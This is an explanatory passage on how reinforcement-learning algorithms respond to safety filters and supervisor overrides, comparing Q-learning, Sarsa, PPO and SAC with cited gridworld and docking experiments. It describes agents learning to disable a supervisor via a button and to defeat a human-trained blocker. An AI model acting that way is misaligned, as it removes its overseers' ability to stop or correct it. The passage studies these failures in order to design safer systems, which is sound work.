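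Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a short route or 8 for taking a detour. On the short route, a supervisor stops the robot half the time, and it then gets nothing. The robot can first press a button that disables the supervisor, but this reduces its reward by 1. The short route is therefore worth 5 on average with the supervisor active and 9 if the robot disables it.

Q-learning, which is off-policy, updates the value of an action towards

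r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. If the algorithm records executed actions, it values each action by what happens when that action is really carried out. The maximum assumes that the agent will then be free to take the best next action. In the example, Q-learning values the short route at 10, ignores the supervisor and sees no reason to pay for the button.

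Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the agent's next action. With overrides, the next action could be the one the policy proposes or the one that is executed. If Sarsa uses the proposed action, it also learns as though nobody will intervene. If it uses the executed action, it learns that the short route is worth only 5 and that pressing the button first is worth 9, so it learns to disable the supervisor.

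Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, but one ignores overrides and the other adapts to them. So whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how an agent will respond.

Methods that maximise the total reward of whole runs, such as evolution strategies, adapt more fully to the supervisor than Sarsa with executed actions does. Sarsa with executed actions accounts for later overrides but evaluates its current choice as if it will be carried out. A method that compares whole runs can also learn to make a proposal because of how the supervisor will change it, such as proposing 3 in order to get 1.

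Langlois and Everitt's experiments in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares, broadly followed this pattern. Q-learning ignored the modifications, while methods that accounted for them learned to avoid the ones that lowered their reward. An agent that adapts may also learn to exploit a filter's mistakes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues found that agents came to defeat a blocker trained on human interventions.

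Ignoring overrides during training does not make an agent safe once they are removed. Q-learning's convergence proof requires the agent to execute every action many times in every state. A sound filter never lets it execute the unsafe actions, so its estimates of their values remain guesses. Even an agent with perfectly accurate values may prefer unsafe actions if the reward does not penalise them.

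### Why PPO and SAC seemed to differ

Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO, which is on-policy, than with SAC, which is off-policy, and that PPO gained more from training with a filter. The modified-action model does not predict the difference in dependence in most of their setups. Both algorithms usually learned from proposed actions, which makes the filter part of the environment, so either could learn to rely on it.

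The evidence for a difference is weak too. SAC succeeded in docking in no more than 6 per cent of two-dimensional episodes in any setup, so its success rate could not fall much. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward had been tuned for PPO. When SAC was trained in two dimensions with the implicit Simplex filter and no penalty, removing the filter lowered its average score from 0.5 to −49, with 357 violations per episode. By that measure, SAC relied on the filter for safety at least as much as PPO did.

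SAC can also be trained on executed actions, as in one of the setups. Its updates then resemble those of the Sarsa version that uses the next proposed action, so in theory it should ignore the filter. Without the filter, these agents still committed 287 violations per episode. This is unsurprising, since the reward did not penalise speeding and the agents had little chance to learn its consequences.

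The benefit to PPO does not seem to be general either. On a pendulum task, Haroon and colleagues found that PPO reached an average interval of only about 0.09 seconds, while DQN, an off-policy algorithm, reached 0.397 seconds. They suggest that rare, large penalties are easier to learn from when an algorithm stores and reuses past experience. An engineer who wants to avoid dependence on the fallback should therefore pay more attention to the penalty and to which action the algorithm records than to whether it is on-policy.

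### Keeping the filter or removing it

If the filter stays in place permanently, depending on it need not reduce performance. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues shows this for a perfect filter. But all four conditions for safety must then hold for as long as the machine operates, and the filter must finish its calculation in time. The safety controller on the roundabout would have been too slow on a real car.

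The designer also has to decide what happens when the filter stops working. If a software crash lets the agent's proposed actions through unchecked, an agent that depends on the filter may become dangerous immediately. The docking agents that relied on the explicit barrier filter broke the speed limit on 93 per cent of steps without it. A better design would switch to the backup controller whenever the filter fails to respond. That controller must be able to run without the filter's software and take over from the machine's current state.

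A filter can also fail by intervening too much. In three-dimensional docking, the implicit barrier filter intervened on almost every step. Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no filter docked 80 per cent of the time on their own and 3 per cent of the time with this filter. Testing an agent without the filter is therefore useful even if the filter will be kept, because the test can show whether the agent or the filter causes the failures.

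Removing the filter saves computation and eliminates these failures. The policy must then be safe on its own, because nothing will correct an unsafe action after deployment. None of the methods above proves that the policy is safe, so the designer has to rely on tests without the filter, under all the conditions that the machine will meet. Even if the policy passes every test, the results only put an upper limit on its plausible failure rate.

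The best choice is often to train the agent to be safe without the filter and keep the filter anyway. Suppose the filter fails in one episode in 1,000. An agent that always speeds without the filter will then break the limit in about one episode in 1,000. If the agent instead proposes something unsafe in only one episode in 1,000, and its failures are independent of the filter's, both will fail together in about one episode in a million.

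Ice can make a policy steer badly and also invalidate the braking model in its filter. An operator can tell from a rising number of interventions that conditions have changed, as they could have with the lighter cart-pole. But if the filter overestimates how well the brakes work, it will accept unsafe actions without recording an intervention.
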